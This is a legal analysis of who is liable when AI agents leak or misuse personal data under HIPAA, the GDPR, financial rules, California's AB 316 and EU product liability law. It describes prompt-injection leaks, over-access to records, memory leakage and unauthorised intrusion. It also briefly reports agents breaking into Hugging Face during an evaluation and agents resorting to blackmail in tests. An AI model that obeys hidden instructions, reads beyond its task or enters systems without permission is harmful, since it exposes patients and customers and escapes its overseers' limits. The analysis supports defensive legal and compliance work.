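# AI agents that leak or misuse personal data: who is liable under existing privacy, health and financial law

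## How AI agents mishandle data, and which laws apply

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to pursue a goal over several steps, with tools such as email, databases and web browsers. Clinics use AI agents to book appointments, banks use them to answer customers, and many kinds of companies use them for refunds, onboarding and technical support. Most of this work involves personal data. Agents sometimes send that data to the wrong person, read more of it than they need, or damage it.

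Laws that predate AI agents mostly determine who is responsible for such a failure. In the United States, the main ones are the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) for health data and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 for financial data. In the European Union, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Consumer protection law and general liability law fill some of the gaps. None of these laws mentions AI agents. They assign duties to organisations by role, and a single agent often has three organisations behind it: the *deployer* that puts it into use, the *vendor* that supplies the agent product, and the *model developer* that trains the underlying language model.

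### What an agent does with data

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by a loop in which it receives a goal from a person, breaks the goal into sub-tasks, acts by calling tools or other agents, observes the results, revises its plan, and repeats until it reaches the goal or hits a stopping condition. People check on the agent far less often than it acts.

Suppose a receptionist asks an agent to move a patient's follow-up visit. The agent turns the request into a database query, and the software around the model copies the returned rows into the model's *context*, the text the model works from at each step. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the patient's details have now left the clinic, which is lawful if the right contracts are in place. The agent may then send a name and phone number to an outside text-message service. It may also save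 a note to memory that the patient prefers mornings. Then it changes the calendar and reports that the visit has moved, and that report may be all the receptionist sees.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, treats the middle of this sequence as a weak point. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) describes calls to internet services as, in effect, partial outputs to the outside world, which can carry personal data without the user or the organisation noticing. Memory is another weak point. A language model has none of its own, so developers add it as a separate component, with a short-term part for the current job and a long-term part that lasts across sessions. Activity logs also store data, and if one agent does several unrelated jobs, its logs can collect some data about everyone involved in them.

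With a chatbot, an organisation could protect privacy at a single checkpoint by filtering the answer before the user saw it. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) argue in *Agents That Know Too Much* that agents remove this checkpoint because sensitive data passes through queries, retrieved rows, tool calls and memory before there is an answer to filter. Agents also tend to have wider permissions than any one task requires.

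These problems differ from the more familiar worry that a model will repeat fragments of its training data. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with protecting users' chats from direct exposure. Leaks by agents and two other topics made up the remaining 8%. The distinction matters for liability because training data may come from anywhere on the web, whereas the data an agent leaks usually comes from an organisation that collected it for a purpose, owed duties about it, and then gave the agent access to it.

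### Six failure modes

Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that there is no settled list of the ways agents mishandle data. Their list, from a joint project of the South Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, has five categories and leaves out attacks. Six categories fit the legal questions better, because liability can depend on whether data left the organisation, whether an outsider caused the failure, and whose system the agent was in.

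*Misdirected disclosure* means that an agent sends data to someone who should not have it, with no attacker involved. For example, a scheduling agent might email one patient's test results to another patient with the same surname. Baek and colleagues tested a similar case. An agent had to arrange a meeting with a partner company and circulate a summary of the last one, working from notes that also recorded an internal plan to consider suing the partner. To do this safely, the agent had to leave the possible lawsuit out of the partner's summary and mention it only to colleagues. None of the three agents tested was fully correct and fully safe across all twelve such everyday tasks.

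An agent can also mishandle personal data by reading more of it than the task needs, whether or not it passes the data on. This is called *over-access*. For example, an agent asked to interpret a blood test might also open the patient's name, address and identity number. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) tested for this in *Accessed, never disclosed* by planting traceable marker strings in synthetic patient records and setting clinical tasks that required no identifiers. Several models opened the identifiers anyway, often with no sign of it in the final answer, so an organisation that checks only what its agent writes would miss it.

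*Disclosure caused by prompt injection* involves an attacker. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them. This works because language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text. For example, an invoice contains an instruction in white-on-white text to forward the customer list, and the agent forwards it. The data may end up in the same hands as after a misdirected email, but it makes sense to treat the two separately because here a third party has done something wrong, and every defendant will want to blame that party.

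*Leakage through memory or between agents* occurs when data ends up somewhere it wasn't meant to go, such as when an agent recalls one patient's health details in a session with another user. Data can leak in more ways when several agents share a job. In tests for *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, shared memory and messages between agents contained about twice as many privacy violations as the final outputs did.

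*Alteration or deletion of records* mishandles data without leaking it. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes active files because they match the word "old". HIPAA and the GDPR require organisations to keep data accurate and available as well as confidential, and a patient whose allergy note is deleted may be worse off than one whose note leaks.

The last mode is *intrusion into someone else's system*, in which an agent enters a computer it has no permission to use. An agent that cannot see a partner hospital's calendar might find a password in an old email and log in. In a much larger case in July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The people whose data an intruding agent exposes may have no relationship with its deployer, so laws built around an organisation and its own customers or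 patients are awkward to apply.

One incident can involve several of these modes. Lahjouji and Colaco separate what an incident discloses from what triggers it. Prompt injection is a trigger, while most of the other modes are outcomes. The list includes both because the trigger often changes who is at fault. The general remedy for all six modes is *containment*, meaning technical and organisational limits on what an agent can read, send and change, and monitoring to detect when it exceeds them.

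### The clinic example

A clinic in the United States uses a vendor's scheduling agent, which runs on another company's model. A patient asks for a later appointment. To move it, the agent needs the patient's name, phone number, visit type and a list of free slots. Instead, it reads the patient's whole file, including diagnoses, prescriptions and insurance details. The agent then opens a malicious message with hidden instructions to forward the file to an outside address, and it emails the file to a stranger.

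The example contains two failures. The first was that the agent read more of the file than it needed, which no attacker caused. If it had opened only the appointment details, the malicious message would have yielded little more than a name and a phone number. Without the message, the agent would still have read the whole file, and quite possibly nobody would ever have known.

Any of the three companies might have prevented the harm. The clinic could have limited the agent to the appointment book. The vendor could have blocked emails to unknown addresses or required a person to approve them. Better training by the model developer might have made the model more resistant to hidden instructions. But no company controlled the whole chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes this as a general difficulty. Model developers have the technical expertise but cannot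 fully foresee risks that arise only once someone connects the model to particular tools. Deployers know the setting but understand the model less well. The stranger is the most culpable but probably the hardest to find, so in practice the dispute will be among the three companies.

If the deployer is a bank, the file contains account numbers and balances, and the financial rules apply. If the deployer is a hospital in the EU, the GDPR applies. The technical failure is the same in each case, so any difference in outcome comes from the law.

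### The three main regimes

HIPAA applies to covered entities and their business associates. *Covered entities* are health plans, clearinghouses that convert health data into standard formats, and health providers that send information electronically for certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims. *Business associates* are outside people or companies that handle health data on a covered entity's behalf. They need a written contract with the covered entity, and parts of HIPAA also apply to them directly. Anyone who fits neither definition has no duties under the HIPAA rules, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

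HIPAA covers *protected health information* (PHI), which is essentially information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person or could reasonably be used to do so, according to Wright State University's *HIPAA Overview*. A name beside an appointment at a cancer clinic would normally qualify. The Privacy Rule governs the use and disclosure of PHI, and the Security Rule requires safeguards for PHI in electronic form. The HHS Office for Civil Rights enforces both through investigations and civil penalties, and state attorneys general can also sue. HHS amended the Privacy Rule in November 2026, as Hughes reported in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (2026). It has delayed its final revision of the Security Rule until July 2027, according to Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until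 2027* (2026).

The GDPR is much broader and protects any information relating to an identifiable living person, with stricter conditions for health data and some other sensitive kinds. It binds the *controller*, who decides why and how to process the data, and the *processor*, who processes it on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. It also applies to organisations outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. National data protection authorities enforce it, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and people who suffer harm can claim compensation in court. The AEPD treats an AI agent as simply a means of processing data. In its example of booking an employee's business trip, it would start with the same analysis whether an office assistant, an outside travel agency or an AI agent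 made the booking, and then consider what the agent adds.

In the US, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires financial institutions to protect their customers' non-public personal information, and different regulators set the detailed rules for different firms. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule covers many non-bank businesses, such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers. Regulation S-P, from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), covers brokers, investment funds and registered investment advisers. Banks follow security guidelines from the banking regulators. All of these regulators expect a firm to oversee its *service providers*, the outside companies that handle customer information for it, and an agent vendor would often be one. Brokers must also supervise their business and keep records of it, under rules enforced by the SEC and the industry's own regulator, FINRA.

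### Laws about AI itself

States have also passed laws specifically for AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It imposes similar duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue but gives them only 72 hours to report incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) from The Paypers, a payments news site.

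Neither law is likely to settle the clinic's case. Both regulate only large model developers, so they don't cover the clinic or most vendors. They also target much greater harm than the leak of one patient's file. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If the model developer broke its reporting duties, the state could seek a penalty, but the patient would gain no claim for the leak.

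The EU's AI Act has a wider reach, and most agents count as AI systems under it. But most of its substantive duties apply only to *high-risk* systems, which are either products or safety components covered by specified EU product laws, or systems intended for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Software that books appointments is probably not high-risk, but draft European Commission guidelines from May 2026 would count a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all of its materials. The question isn't very urgent yet, because EU legislators have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

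The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice explains them and lists four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include leaks of personal data. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act does not deal adequately with agents that move personal data from one setting to another. The Act also contains no right to compensation, so an injured patient in the EU would still have to seek it under the GDPR or national liability law.

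California's AB 316, an AI-specific statute in force since January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously, according to Baker Botts' *When AI Agents Misbehave*. The clinic, the vendor and the model developer therefore cannot use that defense. But the statute does not create the underlying duty, so the patient must still find one in older law and show that one of the three companies breached it.

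## Whose act is it when an AI agent acts?

When a clinic's AI agent emails a patient's file to a stranger, the patient cannot sue the agent. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot owe a duty or pay damages. A duty has to rest on some person, which in law includes a company. The law therefore treats the agent's conduct as the conduct of whoever deployed, supplied or built it, which is called *attribution*.

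The first premise, that software is not a legal person, holds for now. Legislatures could change that, as they did for companies. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission never proposed one. Giving legal personality to an agent with no money would mostly protect the companies behind it from liability.

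The second premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow. If a healthy-looking tree falls on a parked car, the law may well hold nobody liable, because the tree's owner took reasonable care. An unforeseeable software failure might also leave nobody liable. Ruling out the software therefore leaves "some person, or nobody", and gives no basis for choosing among the deployer, the vendor and the model developer.

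Courts can fill this gap in two ways. They can treat the agent's email as the clinic's own, which means the clinic disclosed the file, however careful it was. Or they can set aside whose act the email was and judge the clinic's own conduct: what access it gave the agent, what it tested and whether anyone was watching. Containment makes a leak less likely under either approach, but it is a defence after a leak only under the second.

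### Why agency law fits badly

Agency law seems the natural basis for attributing an AI agent's acts to someone, since it makes one person (the principal) answer for another who acts on the principal's behalf (the legal agent). American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the law. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) divides the Restatement's definition of agency into four elements: the principal shows that it wants the legal agent to act, the legal agent acts on the principal's behalf, the principal has control, and the legal agent agrees or simply performs the service.

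But the definition requires both the principal and the agent to be persons. A comment in the Restatement states that a computer program can be neither a principal nor a legal agent, and is an instrument of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the consequences for the user are the same as if any other instrument had malfunctioned.

That comment stops a deployer from presenting its software as a separate actor, but it does not make the deployer liable for everything the software does. A driver is not usually negligent when well-maintained brakes fail without warning, and a clinic could try to make the same argument about its agent.

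Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a wrong that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. An AI agent cannot commit such a wrong because it owes no legal duties. A hospital whose human clerk carelessly emails a file to the wrong patient can therefore be liable without any fault of its own, but if an AI agent sends the same email, the hospital might escape a negligence claim by showing that it set the agent up with reasonable care.

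Agency law still matters for the companies in the chain, because a vendor is a person under the law and can be a deployer's legal agent. HIPAA has its own rule on that relationship.

### The rogue employee

A deployer might try to argue that its agent went rogue. The obvious precedent is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (1 April 2020). Andrew Skelton, an auditor at Morrisons, was responsible for sending the workforce's payroll data to the company's outside auditors. Because he had a grudge against the company, he also copied the data to a USB stick, posted it on a file-sharing website and later sent it to newspapers. He was sentenced to eight years in prison, and more than 5,500 employees sued Morrisons. The trial judge held Morrisons vicariously liable for Skelton's actions, but not directly liable. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the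 Supreme Court unanimously reversed the finding of vicarious liability.

The court asked whether the leak was so closely connected with Skelton's authorised work that the law could fairly treat it as part of the ordinary course of his employment. According to 5RB, a London barristers' chambers, the court distinguished an employee who is furthering the employer's business, "however misguidedly", from one who is on "a frolic of his own". Skelton fell into the second category because he was pursuing a vendetta. Employment Cases Update notes that the court also said data protection law does not itself exclude vicarious liability, so an employer can still be liable when an employee leaks data while trying to do the job.

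A deployer would struggle to rely on the reasoning in *Morrison*, which limits vicarious liability. A claim over an AI agent's leak normally rests on the deployer's own duties, so it would stand even if the deployer were not vicariously liable.

Even as an analogy, the case mostly works against deployers. An agent is doing the clinic's work badly when it emails the wrong patient or reads a whole file to move one appointment. The closest human parallel to prompt injection is a receptionist whom a caller tricks into reading out a file. The receptionist is still doing the clinic's work, even though following an outsider's instructions looks more like a frolic than the other two mistakes do.

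The hardest case is an agent that leaks data in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it. Baker Botts cites tests that Anthropic ran on 16 major models in 2025, in which some agents resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage. I think a deployer would be wrong to compare such a leak to Skelton's vendetta, because Skelton had interests of his own and the law could punish him for pursuing them.

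 An agent's goals come from its training and its instructions, so behind it there are only the companies that supplied both.

*Morrison* applies directly when a human employee misuses an agent, for example by telling it to pull up a former partner's file. But an organisation cannot avoid liability under the GDPR merely by showing that its staff ignored instructions.

### How courts have answered "the AI did it"

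The best-known answer comes from *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, required customers to request the discount before flying. The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. *AB 316* (2025), by California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses, cites the case as an example of a company trying to blame its software.

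The tribunal used both routes to liability. It treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own, like anything else on its website, and then found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make them accurate. The first route would easily cover an email sent from a clinic's account. But the decision binds no other court, and it concerned a false statement to a customer, which is simpler than a leak involving three companies and an attacker.

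*Mobley v Workday*, a US case about hiring software, extends potential liability to the software's vendor. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and received only rejections, one of them at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday but none of the employers. Federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that this definition could cover Workday (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). On this theory, the legal agent is Workday the company, which allegedly used its software to do a job that employers had delegated to it, namely rejecting candidates and choosing whom to advance.

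Lin imagined a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the employers knowing what it does. She worried that if the vendor were not liable, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. But she said that the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out older applicants is not the employer's legal agent, and neither is the email provider that carries the rejections, because neither product takes part in the decision.

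The theory is weakest on control, because employers cannot inspect the rules Workday's software uses to rank people. Chang replies that the Restatement requires only a right of control, however rarely the principal uses it. Employers can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule individual decisions. A clinic usually has similar powers over a vendor's scheduling agent. Chang also thinks the theory does not cover a developer that only publishes a model's weights for others to run, because no one has delegated anything to the developer.

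No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that on June 22, 2026 she let claims under California's employment discrimination law go ahead, and held that Workday's liability under that law would depend on its own conduct, not on its customers' liability. On November 10, Workday asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse class actions on the other claims. It argues that recruiters made the decisions, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday was a legal agent. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

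*Mobley* is at most suggestive about liability for data leaks. An agent that chooses which records to open and whom to message is more like Workday's screening tool than a spreadsheet. But Lin relied on the words "any agent" in discrimination statutes, and privacy laws mostly assign duties to their own categories, such as business associates and processors.

### What AB 316 leaves open

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

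Under the statute, a defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, including with evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may present evidence of *comparative fault*, the share of the blame that belongs to another person or entity. Legislators added these provisions in September 2025, after two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill to exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved.

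So the clinic could still argue:

- that the patient's losses came from a different breach (causation);
- that nobody had reason to expect this kind of attack (foreseeability);
- that the vendor should have blocked emails to unknown addresses, or that most of the blame belongs to the stranger who wrote the hidden instructions (comparative fault).

The last argument could reduce how much the patient collects. In California, a defendant generally pays only its own share of non-economic damages, such as those for distress. If a jury assigns 60% of the blame to a stranger nobody can find, the patient may never collect 60% of those damages.

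Baker Botts reads the statute as preventing a company from arguing that it lacked control over its agent's decisions, but the text does not go that far. Evidence that a company could neither predict nor prevent what its agent did may bear on foreseeability, which the statute expressly allows companies to contest. Courts will have difficulty separating the two arguments, because "the agent acted autonomously" and "we could not have foreseen what the agent would do" can describe the same facts.

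AB 316 also bars a defence for which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses found no example of a defendant winning. Connecticut has since enacted a narrower bar, which took effect on October 1, 2026, and stops employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

### Is there a liability gap?

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew, but Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that AI programs have no intentions. They argue that the law should therefore apply objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, to the people and companies that design and use these programs. A company should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with software. That principle would remove the odd difference between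 the hospital's clerk and its AI agent.

It is unclear what reasonable behaviour means for a system that fails in unfamiliar ways. An agent may send fewer misdirected emails than a clerk and still follow instructions hidden in white-on-white text that a clerk would never see. Judged against a careful clerk, the agent falls short when it obeys the hidden text. If the test is instead whether the clinic that deployed the agent did so carefully, the answer depends on what the clinic knew about such attacks and what it did to limit them.

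Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* treats the use of AI agents as a principal-agent problem, the economic term for delegating a task to someone who knows more and may have different aims. The software does not have to be a legal agent for this to apply. As Baker Botts summarises the argument, the usual remedies work poorly on AI because pay does not motivate an algorithm, people cannot follow decisions made at machine speed, and nobody can sue the agent. Kolt therefore wants auditors to be able to see agents' decisions and liability to be clearly allocated in advance. In *Inherent and Emergent Liability Issues in LLM-Based Agentic Systems* (2025), Garry Gabison and Patrick Xian extend a similar approach to systems in which agents delegate to other agents, and call for technical means of tracing a failure to its source. These proposals matter to a patient mainly because it is hard to prove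 which company was careless without a record of which component opened the file and why.

Other writers think existing law leaves a gap. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be blamed for a learning machine whose behaviour neither its maker nor its operator can predict. Mihailis Diamantis argues in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that a company can reduce its liability by automating, because the rules of corporate liability assume that companies act through humans. For liability purposes, Diamantis would treat an algorithm as an employee when a company substantially controls it and benefits from it.

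Matthias's gap looks small for most data leaks. Negligence law usually requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. Prompt injection and excessive access are well-known kinds of failure, so a deployer that gives an agent every patient's file and an open email account can hardly claim that a leak was unforeseeable. Diamantis's objection is harder to answer. A deployer that took every reasonable precaution may owe nothing in negligence, even though it would have owed compensation if a clerk had made the same mistake. Whether that is unfair depends on whether liability should fall on whoever is at fault or on whoever benefits from using the agent.

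### When blame moves up the chain

Product liability is the main way to hold a vendor or model developer liable without proving that it was careless. The claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A scheduling agent that obeys instructions hidden in any incoming message could plausibly count as defective.

In the United States, product liability claims face two obstacles. Courts developed the doctrine for tangible goods and disagree about whether it covers software. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed in a case about a teenager's death. The larger obstacle is that the doctrine mainly compensates injury to people and damage to property. A patient whose file leaked has usually suffered neither, and would instead need to sue in negligence, in contract or under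 a statute.

The EU has removed the first obstacle by defining software as a product in its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. The definition covers software that runs on the customer's own computer or in the cloud, but the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An agent vendor would therefore be a manufacturer, and a model developer could also be liable as the maker of a defective component. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. A vendor may not be able to rely for long on an early release date, because the directive's recitals say that a product substantially modified by a software update counts as newly placed on the market.

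Several provisions suit claims about agents. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release and any relevant cybersecurity requirements. They can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A manufacturer also cannot reduce its liability to the victim by showing that a third party contributed to the damage. So in a prompt injection case, the vendor could not deduct the attacker's share of the blame, although a defendant in California might be able to.

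But the directive does not cover a leak that only breaches confidentiality. It provides compensation for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. The recitals distinguish leaking data from destroying or corrupting it, and add that a privacy infringement does not by itself trigger liability. A patient who developed a diagnosed psychiatric illness after a leak might try to claim for it, but one who was only embarrassed or anxious would have to rely on other law, chiefly the GDPR.

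The directive covers destroyed data only if nobody used it for professional purposes. If an agent wipes a person's family photographs, the owner can claim the cost of restoring them. If it deletes an allergy note from a hospital's records, the directive does not cover the loss of the note, because the hospital used it professionally. The patient would have a claim under the directive only if someone then prescribed the wrong drug and it caused an injury.

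## The business associate: who answers for a health-care agent under HIPAA

The clinic with the scheduling agent is a covered entity, so HIPAA binds it directly. HIPAA also binds the vendor, the model developer or the cloud company that hosts the data, but only if that company is a business associate.

### Who counts as a business associate

As of June 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 160.103, in the eCFR's *General Administrative Requirements*) defined a business associate as a person who creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI on behalf of a covered entity, for an activity that HIPAA regulates, other than as a member of that entity's workforce. The definition separately covers lawyers, accountants, consultants and similar professionals whose services involve PHI.

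The regulation's definition of a *person* covers human beings "born alive", trusts, estates, partnerships, corporations and any "other entity, public or private". An AI agent probably isn't such an entity, though a lawyer could argue that it is. Everything else on the list can own property and owe money, and HHS enforces these duties mainly with money penalties.

Any one of *creates, receives, maintains or transmits* is enough. HHS added "maintains" to the general definition in 2013, rejecting document storage companies' argument that they fell outside it because they never looked at the files they kept. HHS explained in the Federal Register's *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013) that a storage company has a lasting opportunity to look at the data, whether or not it ever does.

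The regulated activities include billing, data analysis and practice management, which clearly covers booking appointments. The words *on behalf of* narrow the definition, because many people receive PHI without working for the clinic. A specialist who receives a file to treat the patient is not a business associate, and neither is a stranger who receives a misdirected email from the clinic. A technical link between two systems is not enough either. If a patient authorises the clinic to send records to an app the patient chose, the app's maker is working for the patient and is not the clinic's business associate.

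The *workforce* consists of employees, volunteers, trainees and other persons, paid or not, whose work is under the covered entity's direct control. Only persons can belong to the workforce or be business associates, so an AI agent can do neither, even though it takes the clinic's instructions as an unpaid trainee does. The clinic therefore cannot deal with the agent by training it like a new receptionist or by signing an agreement with it.

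The agent's conduct therefore counts as the conduct of whichever company runs it. If the clinic runs the agent entirely on its own computers, no business associate is involved and the clinic alone is responsible. When the agent opens a file, the clinic *uses* PHI, because the regulation defines use to include examining information inside the organisation that holds it. When the agent emails the file to a stranger, the clinic *discloses* PHI, which means releasing it outside that organisation.

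### The companies behind the agent

Most clinics do not run their own agents, and the vendor's status depends on where the software runs. A vendor that operates the agent on its own servers is a business associate because it receives PHI and usually keeps some of it. The law firm Foley & Lardner writes in *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care* that vendors of AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the notes, are "almost always" business associates. A vendor that sells software for the clinic to install and never handles PHI itself is not a business associate. If its engineers can see patient records when they log in to fix problems, it is one.

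The same test applies to the model developer. If the vendor sends each prompt to the developer's servers, the developer receives PHI and is a business associate too. If the vendor downloads a model with public weights and runs it on machines it controls, the developer receives no PHI. HIPAA would cover only the first developer, even if both models were equally vulnerable to hidden instructions, because its duties depend on whether the developer receives PHI, not on how the model is designed.

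A cloud company that stores the vendor's files is also a business associate, since it maintains PHI. HHS added such *subcontractors* to the definition in 2013. Congress had recently made business associates directly liable, and HHS worried that they would avoid liability by handing the work to someone else. A subcontractor is a person outside the business associate's workforce to whom it delegates a function. HHS gives the example of a firm that shreds documents for a claims administrator. If the subcontractor passes the work on, the next company also becomes a business associate, no matter how far "down the chain" the PHI travels.

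The clinic needs an agreement with the vendor, the vendor needs one with the model developer, and the developer needs one with its host. The clinic does not need a contract with the developer or the host, and may not know who they are. Jordan Cohen, a lawyer at Akerman, remarks in TechTarget's *Key HIPAA compliance considerations for agentic AI tools* on "the sheer number of different business associates" that one AI system can involve. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises health organisations in *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026) to map where the data goes and to check that their agreements expressly permit access by every subcontractor and host.

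### The agreement, and the duties that exist without it

Section 164.504(e), which Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces, governs the contents of a business associate agreement. In outline, the agreement must:

- state what the business associate may do with PHI, and forbid other uses and disclosures except those the law requires;
- require safeguards, including compliance with the Security Rule for electronic PHI;
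- require the business associate to report breaches and any other use or disclosure that the agreement does not allow;
- hold subcontractors to the same restrictions;
- make PHI available so that patients can see it, correct it and learn of certain disclosures;
- give HHS access to the business associate's relevant records;
- require the return or destruction of PHI when the contract ends, if feasible, and let the covered entity terminate for a material violation.

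Some of these terms are harder for an AI agent's vendor to meet than for a billing company. At the end of the contract, the vendor has to find PHI in the agent's long-term memory and activity logs as well as in the main database. If the vendor has trained a model on patient data, deletion may be impractical. Foley & Lardner's *AI Contracts in Health Care* warns that a vendor without a right to keep using the data may have to retrain its models from scratch.

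Reporting security incidents is also difficult, because attempted intrusions count as incidents under HIPAA, and an agent that reads incoming email may receive failed prompt injections every day. According to the law firm Hunton, the parties may decide how detailed and frequent the reports should be. A sensible agreement might require a monthly count of failed attempts and a prompt call about any that succeed.

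HHS can also penalise the business associate directly if it fails to comply with the Security Rule, uses or discloses PHI in ways its agreement forbids, fails to tell the clinic about a breach, or fails to sign agreements with its own subcontractors. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *New HIPAA Requirements for Business Associates and Their Subcontractors* also lists failing to make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum the task needs. The clinic remains responsible for other duties, such as giving patients a notice of its privacy practices.

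A contract cannot remove the vendor's direct duties under HIPAA, but it can determine who pays for a leak. Foley & Lardner report seeing agreements that disclaim nearly all of the vendor's liability to its customer, and note that software contracts commonly cap it at the previous twelve months' fees. If the clinic pays $30,000 a year and a leak costs it $2 million in notices, lawyers and settlements, under such a cap it could recover only $30,000 from the vendor. HHS could still penalise the vendor, but the clinic would not ordinarily receive any of that money.

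If there is no agreement, both companies can be liable. Under HHS guidance on cloud companies, first issued in 2016, a covered entity that lets a cloud company hold PHI without an agreement violates HIPAA, even if nothing leaks. The cloud company is still bound by HIPAA, because its status as a business associate depends on what it does rather than what it has signed.

A company that did not know its customer was uploading patient files has a defence under HIPAA if it corrects the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known, or within a longer period that HHS allows. It can do this by complying with the rules, returning the data securely, or destroying it with the customer's agreement. A company whose ignorance came from its own wilful neglect cannot use the defence.

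### When the vendor's violation is also the clinic's

In addition to answering for its own failures, a covered entity is liable for a civil money penalty when its legal agent violates HIPAA while acting within the scope of the agency, according to the eCFR text of section 160.402(c). The legal agent can be a workforce member or a business associate. A parallel clause makes a business associate liable for its own legal agents, including subcontractors.

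This liability does not require fault by the clinic. Until 2013, a clinic could avoid it by having a proper agreement with the vendor, provided it did not know of a pattern of violations and had not failed to act on one. HHS removed that exception so that a covered entity that delegates a HIPAA duty would remain liable if its legal agent failed to perform it. The clinic must still have a proper agreement, but the agreement no longer protects it from penalties for the vendor's conduct.

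However, only some business associates are legal agents. HHS applies the federal common law of agency, and explained in the Federal Register that the essential factor is the covered entity's right to control how the business associate does the work. The key sign of that right is authority to give "interim instructions", meaning directions while the work is under way. If the clinic can only renegotiate the contract or sue for breach, the vendor is generally not its legal agent. A vendor can be a legal agent even if it is called an "independent contractor" and, as under the Restatement, even if the clinic has never used its right of control.

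An AI agent makes this test harder to apply because the clinic gives instructions constantly, but to software rather than to the vendor. Under a standard subscription, the vendor looks like an independent supplier, because it decides how the AI agent works and updates it for every customer at once, while the clinic can switch features on and off. If a custom contract instead requires the vendor to change the AI agent's behaviour whenever the clinic asks, for instance by stopping it from texting patients about cancer appointments, the vendor is probably the clinic's legal agent, at least for the work the clinic can direct.

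Many products fall between these two cases. The clinic writes standing instructions in plain English on a settings page, and its receptionists give the agent one task after another. This raises the question of whether the clinic controls the vendor.

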